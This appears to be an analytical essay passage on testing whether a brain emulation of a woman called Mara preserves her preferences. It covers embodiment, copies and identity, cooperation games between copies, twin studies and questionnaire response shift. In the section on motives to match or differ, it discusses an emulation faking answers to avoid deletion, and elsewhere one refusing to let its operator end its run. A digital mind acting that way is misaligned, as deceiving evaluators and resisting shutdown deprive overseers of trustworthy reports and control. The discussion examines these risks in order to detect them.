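| New abilities or adjustable pleasure | Lower if waiting becomes easier, higher if immediate pleasures become stronger | Could rise or fall with how the emulation sees its new body | More giving if money becomes less useful to the emulation |

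The entries for the simplified body are based on short-term experiments and a few groups of patients, and those for the third body mostly on reasoning.

### Whether hunger belongs to the person

Suppose Mara's emulation runs in a body simulator that never produces hunger, and it chooses differently from Mara as a result. If hunger was part of Mara, leaving it out is a loss of fidelity. If it was an outside condition, like the weather, then the emulation is in new circumstances and the change in its choices may be faithful to her.

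The answer changes the accounting even when everyone agrees on the measurements. Mara's baseline discount rate was 5%. Suppose her emulation trusts its backups and discounts at 2.6%, and would discount at 3.1% if engineers restored its hunger.

| | Hunger belongs to the person | Hunger belongs to the surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Mara's rate in the emulation's situation (x) | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| Fidelity loss (e − x) | −0.5 points | 0 |
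| Faithful change (x − b) | −1.9 points | −2.4 points |

Zanichelli and colleagues describe two positions on how much an emulation must include. On the first, it must include the entire body and nervous system. On the second, the brain, or even particular regions of it, may be enough. Under the formal definition of emulation, the first position makes the stomach and the ghrelin level part of the system's state. A simulator without them does not reproduce the system, so any change that follows is an error. On the second position, ghrelin is an input, and the model of Mara's brain could be flawless yet never receive it.

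But even under the second position, the engineers bear some responsibility. Zanichelli and colleagues, in their outline of the steps to an emulation, say the interface with the body must convey hormones and neuropeptides as well as light and sound. A simulator without hunger fails that requirement even if the emulation covers only the brain. The fault is then in the interface, and the emulation may still react to the missing signal just as Mara would have.

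Zanichelli and colleagues regard the question of which variables are essential as strictly empirical. Experiments can show whether removing hunger changes an emulation's choices, and if it doesn't, nobody needs to decide whether hunger was part of Mara. If it does, as it probably would for choices about food, the experiment cannot show whether the emulation has lost part of Mara or is choosing as she would if she weren't hungry.

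Linssen and Lemmens instead distinguish the substrate, which physically runs the brain's processes, from the body through which a person perceives and acts. A biological body does both jobs, since it feeds and protects the brain as well as moving about. After uploading, a computer becomes the substrate, and the emulation no longer needs oxygen or nutrients. The emulation still has a body, but an operator can swap that body for another by rerouting signals.

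On this account, hunger no longer serves a purpose because the emulation can't starve. A body without hunger seems to be just another avatar, and the resulting changes could be faithful to the original person. Linssen and Lemmens argue that an emulation needs a body because the brain's systems for sensing and movement are too entangled with judgment and decision-making to separate. This is a good reason to copy those systems and connect them to some kind of body, but not to require an appetite, especially since they accept that the body need not be human-like.

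Their distinction fits hunger badly in another way. They describe the link between brain and body as a stream of nerve signals, which engineers could intercept where the nerves enter the spine. But ghrelin and glucose also reach the brain through the blood and act on cells there. A simulator could deliver every nerve signal correctly and still leave out much of hunger, and it is unclear whether the omission would be in the body or in the brain.

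A stricter view would count any such omission against the copy. Cappuccio (2017) argues in *Mind-upload. The ultimate challenge to the embodied mind theory* that if minds are essentially embodied, a mind's individual identity depends on the details of its physical constituents. If so, even a perfect simulation of Mara's stomach would not make the emulation Mara. The view therefore cannot distinguish good body simulators from bad ones. It also still makes sense to ask whether the emulation chooses as Mara would have, even if it is not Mara.

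A more useful boundary separates the signals that reach the brain from the brain's response to them. Nobody thought Mara became a different person when she ate lunch and stopped being hungry. Her characteristic trait was how she behaved when hungry, such as whether she snapped at people or hurried her decisions. An accurate emulation must keep that response, even in a body that never triggers it. If it would ignore hunger signals that engineers supplied correctly, its brain model is missing something.

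This rule needs an exception for signals that the brain requires to work normally. An adult who lacks thyroid hormone thinks more slowly, so a simulator that left the hormone out would impair the emulation's reasoning. That omission counts as a copying error, just as missing synapses do. Hunger does not need the same protection, because people who have just eaten can think well. But no healthy person goes for years without hunger, so we can't rule out that its permanent absence would slowly affect the brain.

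Removing hunger can still be harmful even if hunger counts as part of the surroundings. If Mara loved her dinners, an accurate copy of her that never wanted another one would have lost something she valued. Her family could fairly complain about the body without claiming that the brain was a bad copy.

The same boundary applies to settings that adjust pleasure. One setting might make simulated soup taste better by changing the signal that reaches the brain, as a better cook would have done, while another might make the brain enjoy any soup more by changing its response, as a drug might. Mara might have made the same choices on that drug, but testers who want to know whether the emulation has kept her ordinary tastes should ask the operator to turn the second setting back before testing.

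## Copies of oneself and choices that affect others

An operator with one scan of Mara can start two emulations from it as easily as one. If scanning ever stops destroying the brain, Mara herself may also be alive to meet them. Her baseline includes a gift of 30 to a stranger but no gift to another Mara, because nobody has ever had to share money with someone who has the same memories and the same children. An accurate emulation's choice would depend on whether it cares about the other instance as it cares about itself, and on whether it expects the other instance to choose as it does. In some games, researchers cannot tell from the choice which of these two motives was behind it.

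### Whether a copy is oneself

In Parfit's best-known case on this question, surgeons move the two halves of a person's brain into two new bodies, and both people who wake up remember the original's life and have her character. They cannot both be the original, because they would then be the same person as each other, and one may be asleep while the other is awake. Yet neither has a better claim to be the original. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is relation R, his name for the psychological links between a person and her later self, and not identity. In this case, relation R connects the original to both survivors.

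In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) considers a scan that leaves the original, Dave, alive. The biological survivor, BioDave, will naturally think that he is Dave and that the emulation, DigiDave, is a copy with no right to Dave's friends or possessions. But if DigiDave is not Dave while the old body is alive, it is hard to see how destroying that body could turn him into Dave. Chalmers counters with a case in which engineers replace 1% of Dave's brain with equivalent circuits every month for 100 months. Dave seems to survive each step and therefore the whole process, and doing it faster should not kill him. Chalmers leans towards the view that people survive uploading but remains unsure.

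Branching-identity accounts hold that one person can continue as several. Critics object that this makes the successors the same person as each other, although their experiences differ from the first minute. Defenders can give up strict identity and follow Parfit in saying that the original person survives as both successors, which Chalmers considers the best reply open to an optimist about uploading. They can also say that two people shared one body all along, but then the number of people in a room today depends on whether an operator copies one of them next year.

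| View | Status of another instance | Reason to share with it | Ending one's own run so that it can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological: a person survives only if her brain or body does | Somebody else, and no emulation is Mara | Affection, as for a relative | Dying for somebody else |
| Closest continuer: a person survives as whatever later being is most closely related to her | Somebody else; if Mara's body survives, only that is Mara | Affection, as for a relative | Dying for somebody else |
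| Parfit's | Not the same person, but Mara survives in it equally well | Strong for Mara before the scan, less clear for the instances afterwards | A small loss just after the split, larger later |
| Branching | Mara, living a second life | Close to concern for one's own later self | Mara continues, but one of her lives ends |

On Parfit's view, relation R connects Mara to each of her instances, but it doesn't connect the instances to each other in the same way. They share Mara's past, but one will never remember what the other does tomorrow or carry out the plans the other makes tonight. Mara could therefore divide her savings equally between two future instances, and each could still put itself first once it was running, even if nobody's view of identity had changed. If the emulation is less generous to its copy than Mara had promised to be, that alone is not evidence of a copying error.

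Philosophers disagree about whether a person survives being copied, so there is no agreed answer that an accurate emulation ought to reach. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, cited by Chalmers, 38% leaned towards saying that a person survives a teleporter that destroys the body and builds a duplicate from new matter, while 31% leaned towards saying the person dies. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* cites a later survey in which 40.1% favoured death and 35.2% survival. Among the 22 practitioners in that forecasting study, 73% at least leaned towards regarding an emulation as genuine revival, and 23% leaned against. The counterfactual standard requires only that the emulation think about its copies as Mara would have, so testers should ask her before the scan how she would think about them.

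### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. The table gives each outcome's value to the emulation, then its value to the copy.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Emulation defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The emulation gets more by defecting whatever the copy does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the copy cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the copy defects. But if both players reason this way, each gets 1, when they could have had 3 by both cooperating.

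Philosophers have long discussed this game between "psychological twins", whose thinking is so similar that they will almost certainly make the same choice. Under causal decision theory, a player considers only what her choice brings about. Her choice cannot affect what her twin does in another room, so she should defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the principle as aiming for a good outcome and not merely for evidence of one. If q is the chance that the copy cooperates, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q, which is always more.

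Evidential decision theory tells a player to treat her own choice as evidence about the copy's. Let p be the chance that the copy makes the same choice as the emulation, whichever that is. Then

value of cooperating = 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p

value of defecting = 1p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p

Cooperating is better when 7p > 5, where p is the chance of matching, so p must be above 5/7, or about 71%. At 90%, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. At 60%, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 2.6, so the emulation should defect.

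According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), many decision theorists, including Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, and Joyce, consider it rational to defect even against a perfect copy. The paper instead recommends cooperating, even with a 90% chance that the two choices will match. Leslie (1991) coined "quasi-causing" for the way a person's act guarantees the same act by an exact double, and argued that it is as good as real causation for getting things done. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, notes that a causal reasoner who sees similarity as mere correlation will defect however similar the players are.

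Mara's way of reasoning about such problems is part of what her emulation should reproduce. If she was a causal reasoner, her emulation should defect unless it cares about the copy. If she was an evidential reasoner, it may cooperate for the first time without any change in its values, because Mara never faced an opponent this likely to choose as she did. Testers could find out which kind of reasoner she was by asking her, before the scan, how she would play against a perfect double.

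The chance of matching may not be close to 1. Two instances have different experiences and different noise from the moment they start. A surviving original and her emulation differ even more, because only the original has a body and a bank account. The rule also assumes that the emulation's own choice is still evidence of what the copy will choose. Suppose the emulation has watched 100 other instances play, and 90 of them cooperated. It then has good reason to expect the next one to cooperate with a chance of about 90%, whatever it does itself. An evidential reasoner should now defect, as a causal one would. Announcing earlier results could therefore end cooperation among emulations that had all been cooperating.

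Caring about the copy is a different reason to cooperate. If the emulation gives the copy's payoff a weight w relative to its own, then when the copy cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is better if w is above 2/3. When the copy defects, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so cooperating is better if w is above 1/4. An emulation with w above 2/3 should therefore cooperate whatever the copy does and whichever decision theory it accepts.

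### Separating care from expected matching

The one-way dictator game removes expected matching almost entirely, because the recipient has nothing to decide. Suppose money has the same logarithmic value as in the earlier formula for Mara's gift, and both players start with nothing. An emulation that gives the recipient's welfare a weight a chooses its gift g to maximise

ln(100 − g) + a ln(g)

At the best gift, giving one more unit costs the emulation as much as it is worth to the emulation for the recipient to have it. This means that 1/(100 − g) = a/g, so

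g = 100a/(1 + a)

Mara's gift of 30 to a stranger corresponds to a weight of 3/7, or about 0.43. A gift of 40 to a copy would mean a weight of 2/3, and a gift of 50 would mean a weight of 1, the same weight the emulation gives itself.

Combining the two games shows that cooperation requires little extra affection for the copy. An evidential reasoner who also gives the copy weight w cooperates only if the chance of matching exceeds (5 − 5w)/(7 − 3w). This threshold is 5/7 when w is 0 and falls to 1/2 when w is 3/7. Mara's emulation could therefore cooperate even if it cared no more about its copy than about a stranger, as long as it thought the copy was more likely than not to make the same choice.

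| Gift to the copy | Choice in the prisoner's dilemma | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Cooperates | Ordinary concern for others, plus an expectation of matching |
| 30 | Defects | Ordinary concern, with causal reasoning or little expectation of matching |
| 50 | Cooperates | Care for the copy is sufficient by itself |
| 50 | Defects | The gift probably follows a rule of equal shares, not equal care |

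These explanations depend on what the emulation expects the copy to do, so testers would have to ask it. For example, at a weight of 3/7, a causal reasoner that thinks the copy will probably defect should also cooperate, because cooperating then gives the copy 5 and lowers the reasoner's own payoff by only 1.

A gift of 50 is ambiguous because it could reflect either a weight of 1 or the common idea that an equal split is fair. Testers could distinguish between these by tripling whatever the emulation gives. Under the logarithmic formula, an emulation with a weight of 1 would still give 50, leaving the copy with 150. An emulation that wanted equal outcomes would give 25, leaving each with 75.

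Choosing the giver by coin toss would spoil the test, because even an emulation that does not care about its copy could have a reason to give 50. It might reason that its copy would have followed the same rule if the coin had landed the other way, and giving 50 is the rule that does best on average across the two outcomes. Assigning the roles openly in advance makes this reasoning less natural, but the emulation could still use it.

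In the trust game, what an emulation can expect back from its copy depends on the copy's character, whichever theory of identity is true. An emulation that sends 10, which the experimenter triples to 30, can expect 12 back if it would return 40% itself, but only 6 if it would return 20%. Someone who would keep the money therefore has more reason to distrust her copy than to distrust a stranger. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, an essay on a society of emulations, likewise suggests that emulations could judge whether a copy would cooperate by examining their own state of mind. It lists several motives a copy might have for cooperating, including agreement with the goal, payment, and a belief that the two are the same person.

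### What identical twins do

Identical twins are the closest thing to copies that anyone has tested, but the resemblance is limited. Segal (2017) reports in *Twins Reared Together and Apart* that the typical correlation between identical twins' personality scores was about 0.5, whether or not they had grown up together. Two emulations of Mara would begin with the same 70 years of memories. Twins, however, have always had separate names, possessions and friends, so they do not have to compete for the same life.

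In *Cooperation and competition between twins*, Segal and Hershberger (1999) had 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs, aged 10 to 82, play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The identical pairs cooperated more, as *Social development of twins* notes, and how steadily twins cooperated was also related to the type of twin. But repeated play mixes several motives. A twin may cooperate out of affection, because they expect the other twin to do the same, or because they fear retaliation in the next round.

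A study of younger twins used a task closer to the dictator game. In *Prosocial and self-interested intra-twin pair behavior in monozygotic and dizygotic twins* (2018), 883 six-year-olds worked for their own benefit and then for their twin's. Their performance when working for their twin did not differ significantly between identical and fraternal pairs. If identical twins care more about each other than fraternal twins do, this task should have had a good chance of showing it, although six-year-olds may not be a good guide to adults.

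Expected matching has more consistent support. Researchers asked twins open questions such as "name a book", then asked them to answer again, trying to match their twin without conferring. In *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins*, 53 pairs of identical twins aged 7 to 13 agreed more often than 85 fraternal pairs or 42 pairs of unrelated siblings of the same age. McGuire, Marelich and colleagues (2014), in *Meeting of minds*, found the same advantage over fraternal twins among people aged 12 to 59, and Niculae, Segal and Marelich (2020) replicated it in *Twin Study of Tacit Coordination*. However, both players want to match in this task, whereas a player in a prisoner's dilemma gains by defecting when the other cooperates.

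Twins' reports of closeness give some support to the idea of extra care. Segal asked twins who had grown up apart how they felt about each other after they had met. About 80% of the identical twins felt closer to their twin, or more familiar with them, than they would with a best friend, compared with about 60% of the fraternal twins. Only 20% to 30% felt that way about the unrelated siblings they had grown up with. Segal thinks noticing similarities in behaviour creates the attraction. If so, two emulations might like each other from the start. But twins who agree to take part in such a study may get on unusually well, and feeling close may not make them more willing to give each other money.

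Jack and Oskar, one of Segal's pairs of identical twins, show how far similar people can diverge. They were born in Trinidad in 1933 and separated at six months. Jack grew up Jewish in Trinidad, while Oskar grew up Catholic in Nazi Germany and belonged to the Hitler Youth. Their first meeting, at age 20, was so cool that they did not expect to see each other again. They later took part in the research, which found them alike in ability and personality, and each realised that in the other's place he would have held the views he now loathed. Two instances of Mara that spent 20 years in different company might have a similar meeting.

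### Closeness, change and generosity

People generally give more to those they feel closer to. *Selfless giving* (Bartels, Kvaran and Nichols, 2013) describes an experiment in which Jones and Rachlin asked people to imagine the 100 people closest to them. Participants chose between keeping a sum of money and splitting 150 dollars equally with someone on the list. Their generosity fell steeply over the first few places and more gently after that, much as the value of a reward falls with delay. A copy might rank above everyone on Mara's list, but that is a guess. Closeness usually grows out of shared experiences, and a new copy remembers Mara's experiences but has never spent a day with the emulation.

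Bartels and colleagues also tested Parfit's idea that people who feel less connected to their future selves have less reason to favour themselves over others. In one experiment, 155 adults decided how much of a possible $6 bonus to donate to charity. Some first read that people's characters change a good deal, and others read that they stay much the same. Those who read about change gave more if the bonus was due in a year, but not if it was due in a week. An experiment with 140 students gave the same result, and the students who read about change were also less patient about their own money.

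An emulation that expects centuries of change should therefore be more generous with money it will receive later, but not with money it has today. Mara's dictator game pays out immediately, so a larger gift there would need a different explanation.

In another experiment, 68 people divided $155 between a friend now and themselves 1 to 50 years in the future. On average, they gave the friend more when they felt more connected to the friend than to their future self. Across the averages for 21 such decisions, the correlation between gifts and relative connection was 0.71. Within individual participants, the median correlation was only 0.10 or 0.34, depending on which task came first, so the pattern poorly predicts any one person's choices. Still, an emulation could easily feel closer to a copy that split off yesterday than to itself in 50 years, and give the copy more.

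Believing that the self does not last may have the opposite effect when death is at stake. *Death and the Self* (Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues, 2018) compared Tibetan Buddhist monastics in India with lay Buddhists, Hindus and Americans. The monastics firmly rejected a lasting self. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated their connection to their future selves at 6 on average, compared with 79 for the Americans. Of the monastics, 95% said the absence of a lasting self helped them cope with the thought of death. The researchers expected them to fear death less and to be more generous.

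They found the reverse. On a seven-point scale, the monastics' fear of the destruction of the self averaged 5.74, while no other group averaged more than 3.63. Thirty senior Buddhist scholars, answering as they thought a good Buddhist should, averaged 2.23. Participants also imagined having a fatal disease and a single dose of medicine that could extend their own life by six months or a stranger's life by a different amount. Among the monastics, 72% said they would keep the medicine even if the stranger would gain more than five years. Between 26% and 34% of the Hindus, Christians and nonreligious Americans said the same.

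Nichols and colleagues suggest that remembering one's past and imagining one's future create a sense of being the same person over time that doctrine does not remove. The monastics may also have stopped believing that this self continues after death, which would have made death seem more final. None of the participants had practised meditation for long periods, which Buddhist teachers consider necessary for shedding the deeper sense of self. The choices were also hypothetical, and monastics differ from other people in many ways besides their beliefs, so the comparison can't show that the doctrine caused the fear.

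Even so, the results are a reason not to predict an emulation's choices from its philosophical views. It might sincerely say that its copy is as much Mara as it is, then give the copy 30 and refuse to let the operator end the emulation's own run. Mara might have done the same, because an accurate copy would inherit both her opinions and any tendency to act against them.

### Rivalry over one life

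Copies may have to compete even if they love each other. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) expected some families of copies to be very loyal and others to fight constantly. To simplify his analysis, he assumed that the original would keep her unique possessions, her spouse and her job, while the copy would start from scratch. But the copy would also remember buying those possessions and marrying that spouse. Two instances of Mara can divide her savings, but when one spends an afternoon alone with her grandchildren, the other misses it.

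Differences in wealth can also make care look like indifference. Suppose Mara is still alive and has 100 more than her emulation. In the dictator game, an emulation that cares about her as much as about itself should give her nothing, since keeping the whole 100 makes them equal. A tester who expected a gift of 50 might conclude that the emulation resented her. The formula must therefore include what both players already have. If they share a bank account, a gift is no evidence of how much the emulation cares about her.

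Instances of the same person can compete for work even when they have no dispute over property. Hanson imagines a contract lawyer who agrees to be copied as long as each copy can earn enough to find its life worth living. If she would accept low pay, her copies could push the wages of all contract lawyers down to about that level. An emulation in this position might vote against making more copies even if it is fond of the existing ones.

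How much copies competed with one another would depend on the law. *3. Uploading*, an essay in a series on AI and ethics, proposes that an original and all her copies share one vote and one set of rights, with rules for dividing them. Each new copy would then reduce the existing copies' shares, which would not happen if each had its own vote. Hanson also asks which copies should be punished for a crime that one of them commits. If all were liable, each would have good reason to watch the others, however much it had trusted them before. Mara might well have become just as suspicious under the same law, in which case the suspicion is a faithful change.

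### Why games with strangers should change less

Learning that it has copies gives the emulation little reason to treat strangers differently. A stranger's welfare matters as much to it as before, and a stranger is no more likely than before to make the same choices it does. If Mara's weight for strangers is still 0.43 and her emulation needs money as much as she did, its gift to a stranger should stay near 30, within the usual retest variation of 5. Its gift to a copy could reasonably be anywhere from nothing to 50, depending on its view of identity and on who has the house.

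There are some exceptions. Instances may share a reputation, so that a stranger cheated by one refuses to deal with any of them. This would be a reason to behave better in repeated dealings, but not in an anonymous dictator game. Hanson also thinks emulations would worry about theft, since a thief could make millions more copies from a single stolen one and put them to work as slaves. An emulation with that fear might trust strangers less but be just as willing to give them money.

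Parfit wrote that after he changed his mind about the self, he cared less about the rest of his own life and more about other people. An emulation that met its copy might change similarly and raise its gift to strangers above 30, though the monastics' answers make this hard to count on. Neither Parfit's experience nor anything else about having copies would explain why an emulation that had given its copy 50 should cut its gift to strangers from 30 to 10.

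## Changed answers without changed preferences

An emulation that cuts its gift to strangers from 30 to 10 may still care about strangers as much as Mara did. It might doubt that the stranger exists, or hope that a low gift will help it in a dispute with its operator. It might also answer a questionnaire differently because it means something different by the same number, even if its preferences match hers.

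### Three ways for a score to shift

Health researchers have studied this problem for decades, partly because people with life-threatening diseases often report a stable or even improving quality of life. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) traces the usual explanation to a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues of an intervention meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although interviews suggested that the intervention had helped. Howard and colleagues suspected that participants had changed their idea of what counts as dogmatic, and called the effect response shift. Response shift is a change in how a person understands or uses a questionnaire that alters the score without a matching change in the thing measured.

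Sprangers and Schwartz later distinguished three forms:

- Changed internal standards (recalibration). Someone rates their back pain at 5 out of 10, then has a kidney stone and rates the same back pain at 3, because they now know what severe pain is like. Similarly, suppose Mara rated her safety at 6 out of 10. Her emulation considers itself exactly as safe, but a server failure that nearly destroyed it has changed its idea of danger, so it answers 8.
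- Changed priorities (reprioritization). After a crash that leaves lasting disability, relationships may matter more to someone's quality of life than physical abilities do. Suppose Mara scored 4 for comfort and 8 for mental sharpness, and gave comfort 70% of the weight when she rated her overall health. That makes 5.2. If her emulation has the same aches and the same sharpness but gives comfort only 30%, its overall rating is 6.8.
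- Changed meaning (reconceptualization). After a depression, someone may start to count exhaustion as part of mental health. The values questionnaire in *Basic Values, Career Orientations, and Career Anchors* describes a person who finds it important to "maintain traditional values or beliefs", and people rate their resemblance to that person from 1 to 6. Mara thought of church and answered 5. Her emulation is just as devout, but it takes "traditional" to mean living as biological people do, and answers 2.

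For anyone measuring values, changed priorities are different from the other two. Ubel, Peeters and Smith (2010), in *Abandoning the language of "response shift"*, object that the term lumps measurement errors such as recalibration together with true causes of changing quality of life. If Mara's emulation would now put up with more pain to keep its mind clear, one of its preferences has changed, and a tester who "corrected" the score would remove the change the test was meant to detect. To help detect this, the tester could ask whether the emulation would accept a treatment that cured its aches but slowed its thinking, and compare its answer with Mara's.

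In *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods*, Sprangers, Sawatzky and colleagues (2023) narrow the definition of response shift. When there is a gap between the change in a score and the change in what it measures, they count it as response shift only if a changed meaning caused it. If painkillers reduce someone's pain and the pain score falls to match, there is no gap. Shading answers to look good does create a gap, but it isn't response shift.

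Response shift is not a copying error either. If the same fright would have changed Mara's idea of danger, an accurate emulation should answer 8 where she answered 6. The score can therefore differ by two points even if the emulation was copied correctly and its values haven't changed.

Choices between sums of money are less prone to this problem than ratings are, because a person can choose a certain 400 without deciding what a rating of 7 means. This may partly explain why Linssen and Koene expect uploading to disturb tests of personality and spirituality most, since people usually take those tests by rating themselves.

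### How researchers detect response shift

The most common method is the then-test. At the second session, people rate their present state and then re-rate their state at the first session. Suppose Mara rated her safety at 6 before the scan. Her emulation rates its own safety at 8 and, looking back, also rates Mara's safety before the scan at 8. The difference between the two ratings of Mara's safety before the scan, 6 and 8, is recalibration. The real change is the difference between the emulation's two ratings, which is zero.

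The then-test assumes that people use the same standard for both later ratings and remember their earlier state accurately. *Critical examination of current response shift methods and proposal for advancing new methods* (Sébille, Lix and colleagues, 2021) lists several ways these assumptions can fail. People may infer their earlier state from their current one and how much they think they must have changed. To justify the effort they put into a treatment, they may also rate their earlier state too low. Someone who gave up a biological body to become an emulation would have an unusually strong motive to do this.

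Structural equation models look for response shift in the pattern of answers across many people. Verdam, Oort and Sprangers (2021), in *Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift*, explain the method with a questionnaire on physical, mental and social health. In the simplest case, where an item reflects only one of these,

average score on an item = τ + λκ

where κ is the average level of the underlying trait, such as physical health, λ is how strongly the item reflects that trait, and τ is the item's starting level. The researchers first require τ and λ to be the same at both sessions. If that model fits the data badly, they look for the items responsible:

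- A change in τ suggests recalibration. Patients who have got used to nausea, for example, report less of it at the same level of physical health.
- A change in the size of λ suggests changed priorities, as when anxiety starts to count for more in mental health.
- If λ changes from zero to some other value, or the reverse, the meaning has probably changed. Answers about relations at work might begin to reflect physical health, for instance.

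*Detecting response shift in health-related quality of life measurement* applied the method to patients with high blood pressure before and after a four-week programme. At the second session, they rated their social functioning higher than their general mental health would predict, which the study interprets as recalibration. But the method assumes that most people shift in the same direction, and on only a few items. It can also misclassify a real change as a shift. For example, Sébille and colleagues point out that a drug that relieves only acute pain would lower answers about acute pain relative to the other pain items, even if nobody's standards had changed.

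The method also needs a group of people, so it could not diagnose Mara's emulation from her case alone. Restarting the emulation many times would not help much, since the runs would differ mainly because of noise and there would still be only one Mara to compare them with.

In appraisal methods, researchers ask people what they were thinking of when they answered and whom or what they compared themselves with. They then check whether changes in this reasoning explain changes in the score that health and other known influences do not. These methods rely on people being able to notice and describe how they answer. Sprangers and colleagues doubt that current questionnaires separate how people judge their quality of life from the quality of life itself. They also think it unlikely that one such questionnaire, given at the end of a long session, could capture the thinking behind every earlier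 answer.

Interviews suit a single emulation better. Schick-Makaroff, Davey and colleagues (2026), in *Response shifting*, reviewed 14 interview-based studies of response shift, and in all of them the researchers inferred that it had occurred. In one, 15 of 28 stem-cell transplant recipients said they had changed their idea of a good quality of life, and some of these called theirs good for their age or given what they had been through. Sixteen said their priorities had changed. In another, men treated for prostate cancer readily reported sexual and urinary problems when asked, but had left them out when rating their health because they did not consider them health problems. Likewise, an emulation whose left arm has not worked for a month might call its health perfect and mention the arm only when asked.

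The unanimous result is less impressive because the review included only studies that set out to examine response shift. Ten of the 14 also mentioned other possible explanations, such as faulty memory. Many patients struggled to explain their reasoning, and the researchers often found it hard to separate changed priorities from changed meanings. Sprangers and colleagues conclude that no existing quantitative method can firmly attribute its results to a change of meaning. A tester who finds signs of response shift in an emulation therefore has reason to question the score but cannot yet explain it.

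### How common and how large the shifts are

Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, found that 130 of 150 studies that looked for response shift detected it at least once. Many of the studies made dozens of comparisons, however, and only 793 of the 4,868 comparisons (16%) showed a shift.

In a follow-up with the same main title, Sawatzky, Verdam and colleagues (2024) analysed 171 studies and estimated a 20% chance of detecting a shift in any one comparison. The chance was 30% with the then-test, 14% with structural equation models and similar techniques, and 50% with methods based on regression. Recalibration was about twice as likely to appear as changed priorities or meanings. The kind of patient made little difference, which suggests that the detection rate reflects the researchers' methods as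 much as the people studied.

The average shift was 0.30 standard deviations. On a six-point item where people's answers have a standard deviation of 1, that is 0.3 points, so a shift of this size could not explain a fall from 5 to 2. It could still bias an average over many items. Most of the estimates come from the then-test, which relies on memory. The researchers also ignored the direction of each shift, so chance differences in opposite directions added to the average instead of cancelling out. The typical shift may well be smaller than 0.30, although an average is a poor guide to how far one person can move.

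Verdam, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of response shift on change in patient-reported outcomes*, asked whether allowing for response shift would alter a study's conclusions. Of 89 studies with enough information, 61 had at least one result whose statistical significance, size or practical implication changed. A decision, such as whether a treatment was worth its cost, changed in only seven. In one study of 356 adolescents, an apparent decline in mood became an improvement. Conclusions changed in 79% of the studies that used the then-test and 29% of those that used structural equation models. A quarter of the results with no detected shift also changed, so some of these changes probably reflect small differences that crossed a threshold.

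The time between tests also seems to matter. In the 2024 analysis, shifts averaged 0.45 standard deviations when the sessions were more than a year apart and 0.29 when they were one to six months apart. *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a 2026 study of knee surgery, also describes response shift as less of a concern over short periods. This supports Linssen and Koene's suggestion to test an emulation right after the upload. But Sprangers and colleagues point out that a severe shock, such as a car accident, can change people's answers directly, and learning that one is an emulation would be a very severe shock.

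### Reasons to match the original or to differ from her

An emulation that knows how others will use its answers may not answer sincerely. Linssen and Koene treat faking and exaggeration as ordinary problems of test reliability, but an emulation could have much stronger motives to do either than most test-takers have.

Suppose the operator will keep running Mara's emulation only if it matches her baseline. The emulation remembers that she switched from taking 1,000 now to waiting a year when the later sum reached 1,050. Because it trusts its backups, its own switching point is about 1,031. If the tester offers 1,040 in a year, which is worth about 1,008 to the emulation today, it can pass for Mara by taking the 1,000 and lose only about 8. Experimenters often pay people according to their choices to encourage honest answers, but no ordinary payment would outweigh the threat of deletion.

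An emulation that deliberately matches the original's answers could match them too closely. If the original's answers on five unrelated tests typically vary between sessions with a standard deviation of 5 points, the chance that an honest copy would be within 1 point of the baseline on all five is about 1 in 10,000. People who like round numbers do repeat their answers exactly, so the emulation's match should be compared with how closely Mara matched herself from one session to the next. A deliberate match should also be closer on questions whose answers the emulation remembers than on new questions about the same preference. The emulation could calculate what a 5% discount rate implies for a new sum of money, but it would find it harder to calculate how many afternoons with her grandchildren Mara would have given up.

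Other emulations would gain by differing from the original. One might want to escape the original's debts and promises, or to have a court recognise it as a separate person. Linssen and Koene want clear rules on who is liable for defects that arise during uploading. If those rules provided compensation, an emulation would have a reason to appear defective.

An emulation that exaggerates its differences should differ most on the tests it thinks people will notice, including tests unrelated to its new situation. It would also have to keep its answers consistent. Linssen and Koene suggest dividing a test into two halves and comparing the results, and invented preferences may well agree less across the halves than real ones. They may also conflict with everyday behaviour. If the emulation says it would take 1,000 now over 1,200 in a year but saves most of its own income at 3%, the tester should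 suspect a false answer before suspecting a copying error.

The emulation's bluff could itself be faithful to Mara, if she would have bluffed with so much at stake. The bluff would then show that her cunning had survived, but nothing about her discount rate.

### Memory of the earlier test

Even an emulation with nothing to gain may repeat Mara's answers because it remembers giving them. Repeating an answer takes less effort than thinking again, and some people feel they ought to be consistent. If Mara took her last test the day before the scan, the emulation may feel that it is taking its first test only a day later, even if the scan was years ago.

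Agreement that comes from memory should be strongest for recent sessions and for simple or striking questions. It should weaken as the emulation forgets or when the tester rewords the questions. Agreement that comes from fear of deletion should depend more on the stakes and could last indefinitely if the emulation has access to Mara's test records.

Forgetting can also make preferences appear to have changed when they haven't. In one interview method that Sébille and colleagues describe, people name the five areas of life that matter most to them and divide 100 points among those areas. If someone forgets to mention an area, its points go to other areas, even if the person cares about those no more than before. For example, if Mara gave 20 points to her church and her emulation forgets to list it, the emulation may give those points to family or safety, which will then appear to have become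 more important. If the emulation merely forgot, a reminder should restore the old weights.

### Payments that are worth less or more

A payment of 1,000 may mean little to an emulation that has no use for money. As with adjustable pleasure, this indifference alone should not change a careful chooser's answers about patience or gambles. But people take less care when little depends on their answers, and an emulation might too.

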